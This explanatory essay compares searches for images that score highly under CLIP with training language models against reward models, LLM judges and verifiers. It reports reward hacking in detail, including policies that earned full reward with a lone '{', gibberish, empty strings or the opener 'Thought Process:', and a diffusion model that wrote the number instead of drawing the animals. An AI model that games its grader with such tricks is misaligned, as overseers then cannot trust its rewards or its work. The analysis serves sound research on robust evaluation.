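# What Optimizing Images Against Frozen Vision-Language Scorers Reveals About Optimizing Against Learned Judges

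## Scorers, generators and judges: what is being optimized

A learned judge is a trained model whose score serves as a target for optimization. A search or training run produces outputs, the judge scores them, and the process adjusts later outputs to raise the score. Two fields have done this on a large scale. From 2021, artists and programmers made pictures from text by searching for the image that scored highest under CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a picture fits a caption. They soon found that a higher score did not always mean a better picture, and they worked out remedies by trial and error. Developers now train large language models against other models that grade their answers. How far the experience with CLIP applies to language models depends on how similar the two procedures are.

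### Searching for an image that CLIP scores highly

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both networks on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. They first tried predicting the exact words of each caption, but this was slow to learn, so they switched to the easier task of matching images with texts. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, describes the task as picking the text that belongs to a given image out of 32,768 randomly sampled snippets.

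Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and compares every image with every text. Training pushes the similarity of the N true pairs up and that of the N² − N false pairs down. With N at 32,768, that makes about 1.07 billion false pairs per step. The loss is a symmetric cross-entropy: it penalizes the model when an image's true text gets a low probability among all the texts in the batch, and likewise when a text's true image does. The similarity itself is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, and this number is the CLIP score. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, write it for a text T and an image I as

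$$s_{\text{CLIP}}(T, I) = \frac{\langle f_{\text{text}}(T),\, f_{\text{image}}(I)\rangle}{\lVert f_{\text{text}}(T)\rVert \cdot \lVert f_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert}$$

where the two functions f are the encoders. The score is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training gave it a relative meaning only: the true caption should beat the other captions in the batch. And since the training images were ones that people had put online with some text, CLIP had little occasion to learn how to score the odd images that a search can arrive at.

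The method that Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, describe had been public since April 2021, and people had used it more than 10 million times on commercial websites alone. It joins CLIP to VQGAN, an image generator whose decoder builds a picture from a grid of vectors, the latent. For a prompt such as "the Tower of Babel by J.M.W. Turner", the basic loop runs as follows:

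1. Start from an image of random pixel values, and take its latent.
2. Decode the latent into an image.
3. Embed the image and the prompt with CLIP. The loss is the squared spherical distance between the two embeddings, which shrinks as their cosine similarity grows.
4. Backpropagate, that is, work out through CLIP and then through the decoder how the loss would change with each number in the latent.
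5. Move the latent a little in the direction that lowers the loss, using the optimizer Adam at a learning rate of 0.15. Return to step 2, for 400 iterations in all.

CLIP stays a frozen scorer throughout: its weights do not change, and neither do VQGAN's. Only the latent moves. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, with g for the generator and ξ for its latent code, searches of this family solve

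$$\max_{\xi}\; s_{\text{CLIP}}(T, g(\xi))$$

and they solve it afresh for every picture. One run took Crowson and colleagues about three minutes on a V100 graphics card and over fifteen on an older K80. Their full method also scores many altered copies of the image at each step and penalizes large values in the latent.

With those additions, human raters gave the images a mean of 4.6 out of 5 for fit with the text on twelve prompts, against 3.3 for the best rival method. This was despite the team picking the best of five images for each rival. The raters' instructions put fit with the prompt above image quality, so the test favoured a method that optimizes fit. Still, the result shows that searching against a frozen scorer can give people what they asked for.

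Other methods keep the scorer but change what the search acts on. Direct pixel ascent drops the generator and uses the gradient to change the pixels themselves. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, note that this leaves a lot of room, since an image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers and CLIP compresses them to 512. The plain version typically produces an image that scores close to a perfect match but looks like noise. Guided diffusion uses a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from noise and removing it over many steps. Guidance steers each step towards the prompt or towards a higher score.

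Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step as an action and rewards only the finished picture. Its method, DDPO, makes the steps that led to high rewards more probable. DDPO needs only a number from the scorer, so even the size of the image file can serve as a reward. One of the paper's scorers was an aesthetics predictor, a linear model fitted to 176,000 human ratings using CLIP embeddings. For another reward, the vision-language model LLaVA described the picture, and a text-similarity measure compared the description with the prompt. The team trained a single generator on up to 398 prompts at once, and the improvement carried over to prompts outside the training set.

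### How learned judges grade text

In the language setting, the generator is a language model, called the policy. It receives a prompt x and writes a response y as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

A reward model gives the response a single number that stands for human preference. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, sets out the standard recipe. Labelers saw between four and nine responses to the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, each with a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l. The team took a language model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a scalar r, and trained it on these pairs. The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that *Foundations of Large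 Language Models* (2025), a textbook, presents as a simple and widely used choice:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability over all pairs. If one response scores one point higher than another, the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler will prefer it. A two-point lead raises this to 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Similarly, a CLIP score means little except in comparison with other CLIP scores.

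A reward model is imperfect before anyone optimizes against it. When the InstructGPT team held out one group of labelers at a time, reward models trained on the other groups predicted the held-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy. Some of the error comes from disagreement among people, since the training labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

Preferences can also come from a language model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) built 66,000 training pairs for its helpfulness reward model by having an earlier language model compare responses. That model judged each pair four times, with the two responses in random order. DeepSeek-AI then averaged the verdicts and kept only the pairs with a clear winner.

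An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts or trains to grade responses, instead of fitting a separate scorer. For open-ended tasks, the prompt often contains a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how the rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, an LLM judge assesses each one, and a formula combines the results into one number. The reward then depends heavily on how well the judge applies the criteria.

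A verifier only decides whether an answer matches a reference answer. It may be an ordinary program. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the usual examples, in which a rule checks the boxed final answer to a mathematics problem and a compiler runs submitted code against test cases. Such rules fail on free-form answers, because one correct answer can take many forms, so DeepSeek used a trained model to decide whether those responses matched. A model-based verifier is also a learned judge, and its weakness is measured by its false-positive rate, the share of cases in which it accepts a given wrong output as correct. DeepSeek-AI kept neural reward models out of the reasoning part of R1's training because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning.

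### From grades to better-scoring text

The simplest use of a grade is best-of-n: draw n responses from the policy, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. The policy's weights stay as they were. Selection nevertheless shifts the distribution of what comes out, and the usual measure of that shift is the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute it for best-of-n as

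$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to about 1.8 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) for 16 samples and about 5.9 for 1,000. Because it grows with the logarithm of n, each further step away from the starting model takes many more samples than the one before.

Policy-gradient training changes the weights. The policy samples a response, the judge scores it, and an update makes the response's tokens more probable in proportion to the score. On average, the update to the weights θ of a policy π follows

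$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

This method multiplies the gradient of the policy's log-probability by the judge's score. It doesn't require differentiating through the judge, so the judge can be a program or a model behind a paid interface. DDPO uses the same estimator on images. The InstructGPT team used PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update, and subtracted a penalty from the score for moving away from the starting model.

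Many developers of reasoning models use GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the policy samples a group of G answers, and the judge gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. Each answer's advantage, the multiplier in its update, is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

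All tokens in an answer receive the same advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the update intuitively as comparing several answers to one question. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers per question, and DeepSeek-R1 sampled 16.

Suppose a verifier grades eight answers, giving a reward of 1 to the one it accepts and 0 to the rest. After the division, the accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If the verifier accepts seven of the eight, each accepted answer gets only about 0.4. If it accepts all or none, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group gives the policy no training signal. A lone accepted answer on a hard question therefore moves the policy most, even if the verifier was wrong to accept it.

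All of this works on answers that the policy already produces with some frequency. The DeepSeekMath team found that, on two mathematics benchmarks, GRPO made the majority answer among K samples right more often but did not improve the chance that at least one of the K was right. They concluded that training had mostly raised the probability of correct answers the model could already give. The same limit applies to cheating. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), which trains policies with a model-based verifier as the only reward, starts from the observation that GRPO can reinforce a pattern only if the policy samples it and the judge rewards it.

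### Proxy, gold and what differs between the settings

In both settings the optimizer raises a proxy score, a substitute for a better measure of quality that is harder to obtain, called the gold score. For VQGAN-CLIP the proxy is the CLIP score, and the gold score could be a person's rating of how well the picture fits the prompt. For a chatbot the proxy is the reward model's score, and the gold score is what people would prefer after reading carefully. Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized against the small models, the large model's score first rose and then fell.

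Over-optimization means continuing to raise the proxy score after the gold score has stopped rising or begun to fall. Goodhart's law is the general adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One form of over-optimization is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its proxy score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this description to human feedback, AI feedback and verifiable rewards alike, since each replaces a rich objective with a simpler evaluator. The description also fits CLIP, but optimizing against CLIP may not fail in the same ways, because the optimizers differ in at least three respects.

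| | Image search against CLIP | Language model trained against a judge |
|---|---|---|
| What the output consists of | Continuous pixel values | Discrete tokens |
| What the optimizer gets from the judge | The score and its gradient | The score only |
| What the optimizer changes | One image, for one prompt | A whole policy, for all prompts |

The columns describe the typical cases, and some methods fall between them. DDPO makes images but gets only a score and trains a whole generator. Best-of-n picks a single response and leaves the policy unchanged. When a failure appears in only one setting, these cases help identify which difference is responsible.

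The question is which failures of image optimization recur when a language model trains against a learned judge, and which remedies still work. The differences in the table suggest that only some will carry over. Exploiting a judge should be harder with text in two ways. Tokens are discrete, so they can't be changed by imperceptibly small amounts as pixels can. A policy trained with GRPO also has to sample a flaw before it can learn to exploit it, whereas gradients can lead an image optimizer to flaws that no ordinary sample would contain. But training a whole policy can make a flaw more damaging, because the policy can learn a string that the judge wrongly accepts and repeat it on every prompt, while a flaw found by searching for one picture stays in that picture. The remedies may also be harder to apply to text. A cropped photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, but it is less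 obvious what the equivalent change would be for the answer to an equation.

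## Meaningless patterns that score highly

A search against a learned judge fails most simply when it produces an output that scores highly but shows a person nothing of what the prompt asked for. Image classifiers have the same weakness, so researchers had explained much of this before CLIP existed. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, in a carefully chosen direction, so that a model's output for it is badly wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes how this happens, and much later work starts from its account.

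### How small changes add up

Take a very simple scorer, which multiplies each of an image's n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Now change every pixel by the same small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every one of these changes raises the score. If m is the average size of a weight, the total rise is

$$w^\top (x + \eta) - w^\top x = w^\top \eta = \varepsilon\, m\, n, \qquad \eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$$

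The rise in score grows in proportion to n, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same strength has far less effect because its contributions to the score mostly cancel. If all weights have the same size, noise typically shifts the score by εm√n, which for a 224 by 224 pixel image is about 388 times less than the shift from a change aligned with the weights. An aligned change can therefore ruin a photograph's score even when equally faint noise barely affects it.

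A neural network is not a weighted sum, but its gradient can stand in for the weights, since it gives the effect on the score of brightening each pixel a little. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step along it:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x s(x)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues used such steps to push classifiers towards wrong answers. With ε at 0.25 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On photographs, a step of 0.007 changed a classifier's answer without a difference that a person could see.

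They attribute this to networks being nearly linear, which is probably too simple. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random directions. A weaker form of the adding-up argument still holds, because it needs the score to keep rising over a distance of ε, which doesn't require the score to rise linearly.

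Training constrains a scorer's output at the training inputs and, loosely, near them, but not elsewhere. Goodfellow and colleagues tested digit classifiers on 10,000 images of random noise, and one network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit in 98.35% of cases. They concluded that such models behave sensibly only on a thin manifold, meaning the small set of images that resemble the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used evolutionary search and gradient ascent to make images that no person could recognize but that classifiers labelled with 99.99% confidence.

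### What a search finds in CLIP

CLIP was just as easy to fool. In January 2021, a week after its release, Fort tested it in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*. With no further training, CLIP sorted small photographs into ten classes with 87.37% accuracy. Fort typically needed fewer than 100 gradient steps to alter a photograph so that CLIP assigned over 90% probability to a class Fort had chosen, while the picture still looked much the same.

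Two demonstrations in the FuseDream paper, which Liu and colleagues published later that year, are more informative about making pictures. One applied the gradient sign method to a natural photograph to raise its CLIP score for a text. After a single step, the image looked almost identical but scored much higher.

Liu and colleagues' other demonstration used the ordinary image-generation loop. Starting from a picture of a dog, the search adjusted the latent code of BigGAN, a generator trained on photographs, to maximize the CLIP score for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture changed only slightly in colour and still showed a dog. The generator kept the search to natural-looking images, as intended, but those included a dog that CLIP scored as a cat. When the team averaged the score over randomly altered copies of the image, the same search turned the dog into a white cat, and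 the plain CLIP score rose by a similar amount. The original search had therefore missed a real cat because it found a spurious solution closer to its starting point. The team illustrates each effect with a single picture, so the demonstrations show that these effects occur but not how often.

*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) looked for a single image that would score highly for many unrelated captions. The search started from random pixels and, at each step, raised the image's score for whichever caption currently fitted worst. With the titles of ten famous paintings as captions, CLIP gave the real paintings between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles. The image from the search, which shows nothing recognizable, got 0.54 or 0.55 for every title. Another such image, optimized for 25 classes of the ImageNet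 photograph collection, outscored 99.92% of the real photographs in those classes. In the other 975 classes, which were not used in the search, it outscored 87.3% of the real photographs on average.

CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions, a misalignment known as the modality gap, so even a well-matched pair scores only about 0.3 out of a possible 1. Freiberger and colleagues argue that an image unlike any photograph may therefore have an embedding closer to all ten captions than any painting's. To test this, they shifted the two groups of embeddings towards each other. The image that had beaten 99.92% of photographs now beat 3.2%. But when they searched again using the shifted model, they found an image that beat 63.2%, so the gap explains only part of the weakness. BLIP and SigLIP, two newer models of the same general kind, were also vulnerable.

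Fooling CLIP on many captions also required larger changes to real pictures than fooling it on one. When the team started from an existing photograph, they had to allow changes of up to 15 of the 255 brightness levels, and results were poor at 10 or below. They did not need the gradient, however. An evolutionary search using only scores ran for 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates and produced an image that scored 0.32 to 0.38 on the painting titles, as high as the real paintings or higher. The search had to score over half a million images for a weaker result, but it shows that withholding the gradient does not protect a scorer, and training a language model against a judge also uses only scores.

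### Answers that contain no answer

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the most detailed account of the same failure in language. Programs that check answers to mathematics problems almost never accept a wrong answer, but in this study they rejected 14% of the right ones on average, for example 45° where the reference answer was π/4. The team therefore built a hybrid verifier, in which the program checks each answer first and a model then judges only the answers it rejects.

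The policy was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, without instruction training. The team trained it with GRPO on a set of mathematics problems called DeepscaleR, with eight answers per problem and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They then varied the model inside the verifier. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, as released. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on about 20,000 of its own written judgments, chosen because they agreed with GPT-4o's. On a fixed test set of answers that the program had rejected, fine-tuning raised recall (the share of correct answers that the model accepts) from 0.49 to 0.62 and precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) from 0.68 to 0.73.

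To check whether the rewards stayed accurate during training, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as a held-out judge. At every checkpoint, they drew 1,000 training questions, had the policy answer them, and compared GPT-4o's verdicts with the verifier's. GPT-4o was a reasonable choice because its verdicts closely matched those of two human annotators on 1,000 examples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

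With the released model in the verifier, the training and oracle rewards stayed together, and the policy's best average over six benchmarks was 57.3%, against 55.0% with the program alone. With the fine-tuned model, the rewards stayed together for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward jumped, the oracle reward eventually fell steeply, and the policy's accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. Its best checkpoint reached 55.6%, but this overstates how well the fine-tuned verifier worked, since someone who kept training because the reward was rising would have ended up with a much worse model.

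The policy had stopped answering the questions. Most of its exploits were either a single character, such as "{", or a long run of meaningless characters. One question asked for the sum of 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, with 0.3 as the reference answer, and the policy answered "{". The verifier accepted this, with written reasoning that the brace meant the set {0.3} and that a set with one member is equivalent to that member. In another case, the reference answer was 2039191 and the policy gave a random-looking string. The verifier's reasoning only repeated the string, but its verdict was that the two were equivalent.

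*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports a similar drift in a separate GRPO run. By step 167 the policy was writing gibberish, and the judge accepted one such answer after producing the missing number itself. From step 169 the policy returned empty strings and still received the full reward. Both runs suggest that, unlike CLIP, a judge that writes out its reasoning before its verdict can fill in an answer the policy left out and then grade that answer.

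The same failure occurred on other problem sets. On Skywork-OR1, another mathematics collection, the rewards from Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier diverged from actual correctness at step 400. On general science questions, this happened after about 200 steps. The policy's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 36.4% before training to 35.9% after, whereas training with the program alone raised it to 41.4%.

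Huang and colleagues then tested verifiers outside any training run. They paired each of 471 problems with 13 kinds of worthless answer, including lone symbols and gibberish. This time they included xVerify, a discriminative verifier, which gives its verdict without reasoning first.

| Verifier | Precision / recall | Lone symbols accepted | Mean over 13 kinds | During GRPO training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
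| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, as released | 0.68 / 0.49 | 23.6% | 12.3% | No exploitation seen |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | 0.73 / 0.62 | 29.5% | 18.8% | Exploited after about 450 iterations |
| xVerify-3B, discriminative | 0.90 / 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.4% | No exploitation seen in 550 steps |

Fine-tuning made the small reasoning model more accurate on real answers but, on average, easier to fool with worthless ones. Gibberish was an exception. The model's acceptance of it fell from 20.8% to 10.6%, but the policy still found gibberish that worked. The released model accepted nearly a quarter of the lone symbols in the test, yet no policy exploited this weakness in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find it.

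In the training run with xVerify, the gap between training and oracle reward never exceeded 0.004. The policy's score on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose to 21.7%, higher than with any of the verifiers that write out reasoning. The team suggests that xVerify held up because it writes no intermediate text for a strange answer to derail, or because training on a plain right-or-wrong decision teaches a model to ignore surface features. Their experiments do not separate these explanations, and xVerify also had different training data. Model size does not explain the result, because a version with half a billion parameters accepted just 0.1% of the worthless answers. A bigger limitation is that this was a single run, which went only about 100 steps beyond the point where the fine-tuned verifier had failed.

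### How close the parallel is

In both settings, the optimizer finds inputs unlike those the judge learned to score. Nobody collecting ordinary verdicts labels a lone brace as a wrong answer, just as nobody captions static for CLIP. But judges don't overrate everything unfamiliar. CLIP gave plain noise only 0.12 to 0.18 for the painting titles.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that reward models behave the same way. They trained a policy against the model that ranked first on a standard reward-model benchmark, without requiring the policy to produce readable language. Random tokens received an average reward of −3.42, good answers written by GPT-5 received +17.48, and the gibberish produced by training received +43.78. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gibberish's lead over GPT-5 implies odds of more than 200 billion to one that a labeler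 would prefer the gibberish. A second reward model gave the same order, with −7.94 for random tokens, +8.12 for GPT-5 and +14.81 for the optimized gibberish. These results suggest that most unfamiliar inputs score badly and that finding the ones that score extremely well takes optimization.

The parallel is weaker in what a person would notice. Tokens can't change imperceptibly as pixels can, and anyone who reads a handful of the answers will see that each is a single brace. CLIPMasterPrints, which are plainly not paintings, are more like the language failures than FuseDream's altered photograph is. But someone has to read the outputs to notice the problem, and developers check a training run mainly by its reward.

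Many of the text exploits are also short, so an optimizer can find them by sampling. Among thousands of sampled answers, a policy will occasionally stop after one symbol or return nothing, which is enough for GRPO to reinforce that answer if the judge accepts it. Short answers can also be checked in advance. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) did this for ten reward models, ranking every possible one-token reply to a prompt by its reward. Such an exhaustive search is impossible for the pixels of an image, and it soon becomes impossible for text too, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token replies.

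In one of Zhang and colleagues' attacks, the full texts of 2,048 tokens scored above +30 on average, but the same texts cut off at 1,792 tokens scored about +7, well below GPT-5's answers, so a check of short replies would have missed the problem. Before any training, the policy behind the +43.78 result averaged −18.15, but about 1% of its outputs already beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, which gave reinforcement learning some high-scoring examples to learn from. Without their special set-up, a policy that starts out writing ordinary prose would rarely sample text like this, so the result is better evidence of what reward models score highly than of what normal training will discover.

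### Hidden signals or plain errors

Researchers disagree about what adversarial examples are, and the disagreement matters for text because the two main readings lead to different expectations about judges.

On one reading, the patterns are real signals. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain patterns that predict the correct label but that people cannot make out, and that small changes can flip. Formally, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the label y on average, and non-robust if the worst allowed change δ can destroy that correlation:

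$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \text{but} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \le 0$$

Training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" took training photographs from ten classes, altered each one faintly until a classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with a dog marked "cat" and a ship marked "frog". Yet a new classifier trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs, where guessing would give 10%, so the faint changes must have carried real information about what cats and frogs look like.

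On the other reading, the patterns are accidents of one model. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) find in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that both kinds of pattern exist. Following an experiment by Preetum Nakkiran, they built adversarial images that fooled one classifier but not four others with the same design and different random starting weights. A classifier trained on these images was 11.3% accurate on ordinary photographs, no better than guessing. After random flips, crops and colour changes, about 86% of the images that had fooled only one classifier went back to their correct label, while 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept the false one. Accidental patterns were common among the faintest attacks and almost absent among stronger ones.

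A third account may connect the two. Neural networks represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so the directions for different features overlap. On this account, the features may be useful, but their overlap causes the errors. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that adversarial images activate many overlapping features at once, and that the overlap was about twice as large in an ordinary model as in one trained to resist attack. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that such overlap is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples. In a synthetic test where the robust features were known, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that a model trained on attacks dropped exactly the non-robust features.

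CLIP's failures do not show whether a high-scoring pattern is meaningful. Fort noticed that a photograph altered to match "frog" also matched "toad", and took this as evidence that the image looks like a frog to the model. But phrases with similar meanings have similar embeddings in CLIP, so an image pushed towards "frog" would land near "toad" even if the pattern were meaningless. A better test is whether a different model also matches the image to "frog".

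The same test works for text judges. A person can see every token, so a hidden signal in text would be a pattern that correlates with good answers but that no reader would accept as evidence. If the patterns are signals of this kind, judges trained on similar data should share the weakness, and a held-out judge from the same family would give little protection. If they are accidents of one judge, almost any other judge should catch them.

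In tests by Huang and colleagues, gibberish fooled the small reasoning model in 20.8% of cases but general-purpose Qwen2.5 models of five sizes in 0.4% or less, so this weakness looks specific to particular judges. Susceptibility to lone symbols follows shared training more closely. The mathematics versions of Qwen2.5 accepted them in 44.4%, 29.7% and 18.9% of cases as size increased, compared with 3.4%, 8.3% and 0.4% for the general versions of the same sizes. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a single colon could earn a false acceptance across datasets, prompt formats and model families. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish differed between their two reward models, but they trained a separate attack on each, so the difference doesn't show that a pattern found on one would fail on the other.

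The readings also differ on whether repairing a judge should make it less accurate. If a judge relies on a useful signal, making it ignore that signal should lower its accuracy on normal inputs. In Crawford and colleagues' image experiments, training a classifier to resist attacks cut its accuracy on unaltered photographs from 94.1% to 87.8%. Among the text verifiers, however, xVerify-3B was more accurate on real answers than the small reasoning model and also accepted almost no lone symbols or gibberish. Rejecting non-answers apparently doesn't make a verifier less accurate, which suggests that accepting them was an error even when many judges did so.

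## Written claims that the judge takes for content

A judge can also give credit for an easily readable statement that the requested content is there. With CLIP, the statement is a word written in the image, and raising the score this way is called a typographic exploit. A text judge can give a phrase that announces a solution the reward meant for an actual solution.

### Why writing changes CLIP's score

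Captions in CLIP's training data often repeat words visible in the picture. According to *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025), such captions are why models of this kind are sensitive to text in images. If a photograph shows a shop sign and the caption gives the shop's name, an image encoder that recognizes the letters will match the pair more easily.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined neurons in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder and found many that respond to both a thing and its name. One neuron responds to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in a drawing, and to an image of the word "spider". Another responds to piggy banks, to the words "price" and "cheap", and to dollar signs. CLIP computes the image's embedding from this layer, so a written word can move the embedding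 in much the same direction as the object would.

In the best-known demonstration, the team taped a piece of paper reading "iPod" to a Granny Smith apple. CLIP then classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty, a higher probability than it had given the correct label for the bare apple, according to Gizmodo. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives figures for pictures with words added digitally. With "iPod" written eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP assigned 95.5% probability to iPod and 0.2% to meerkat. Adding text to a photograph of a chihuahua changed CLIP's top answer from chihuahua, at 17.5%, to pizza, at 83.7%.

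The team also measured success rates on 1,000 photographs, using lettering that changed 7–8% of the pixels. Adding "trash" made the model classify 95.4% of them as waste containers, "shark" made it classify 62.2% as great white sharks, and "meow" made it classify 46.5% as Siamese cats. A word can therefore work even if it is only associated with the class. The team had searched for words that worked well, so these rates describe strong attacks. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites SCAM, a collection of photographs with real handwritten labels, on which 99 vision-language models lost 26% of their accuracy on average.

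### Whether CLIP was wrong about the apple

Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, objected that the apple test proves less than it seems to, because CLIP had to choose from a fixed list of labels that had no entry for an apple with a note on it. CLIP might represent both the apple and the note and still pick "iPod" as the closest label. Gwern Branwen replied with demonstrations in which better-worded candidate labels greatly reduced the effect, and added that recognizing written words was a strength of CLIP.

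*Pixels still beat text* (Fort, 2021) supports Branwen on the last point. Fort pasted handwritten stickers with the correct class name onto 10,000 small test photographs, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. A model that uses writing as evidence will do well when the writing is true, as it usually is on the web.

Better labels help less when a search optimizes an image for CLIP's score. A classifier compares one image with many labels, whereas a basic image search raises the score for a single caption. If the caption is "an iPod", writing "iPod" in the image can raise the score even if CLIP would score "an apple with a note on it" higher, because the search never computes the score for the other caption. The comparison helps only if someone builds it into the objective, as Fort and Whitaker did in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* with the negative prompt "Optical Character Recognition".

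### A diffusion model that wrote the number

In all these tests, a person chose the word and put it in the picture, but Black and colleagues found a typographic exploit that nobody had planned. They were using DDPO to train the image generator Stable Diffusion on prompts of the form "n animals". The reward compared LLaVA's description of a picture with the prompt. The generator learned to write text loosely resembling the number instead of drawing the right number of animals. One picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

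Black and colleagues compared the two texts using the recall version of BERTScore, which measures how well the description covers the words of the prompt and does not penalize extra words. They attribute the exploit to LLaVA interpreting the writing as the number of animals. But using recall probably made the exploit easier, because even an accurate description, such as "a group of turtles under the words six turtles", would cover the whole prompt "six turtles" and earn a high reward.

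The spelling did not have to be right either. In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Noever (2021) found that writing "Grannie" for "Granny" was enough to make a label on a picture lose its effect on CLIP, but a misspelt label on a golf ball still misled the model. Training reinforces whatever lettering scores well, without requiring a rule for which misspellings work. BERTScore also gives partial credit, so a half-legible word may score slightly higher than no word, which would let the lettering develop gradually.

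Black and colleagues present the turtles as an example and do not report how often the generator wrote text instead of drawing the right number of animals. They also had no general remedy. To illustrate each method, they looked through the saved versions of the model and used images from the last one before it began to deteriorate.

Later reports of the same exploit are scarce. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes itself as the first systematic analysis of the subject, found that unrealistic visual artifacts received high rewards in all its settings. These artifacts are closer to adversarial textures than to written claims. The choice of reward may partly explain why reports are scarce. Some newer rewards use object detectors, and writing "six" in an image should not raise the score from a detector that counts turtles. Other projects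 reward lettering on purpose because it is the task. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), for example, includes experiments that reward images for how accurately a program can read the words in them.

### Openers that a judge accepted as solutions

The closest counterpart in language is a failed training run reported in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Zhao, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the smaller model's response, and replied YES or NO. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply, despite a small penalty on it.

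The team then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. Its entire response was "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of cases and "Let's solve this problem step by step." in another 3%. Nearly all the rest were variations on these openers. None of these openers contained an answer, yet the judge marked about 90% of the responses as correct.

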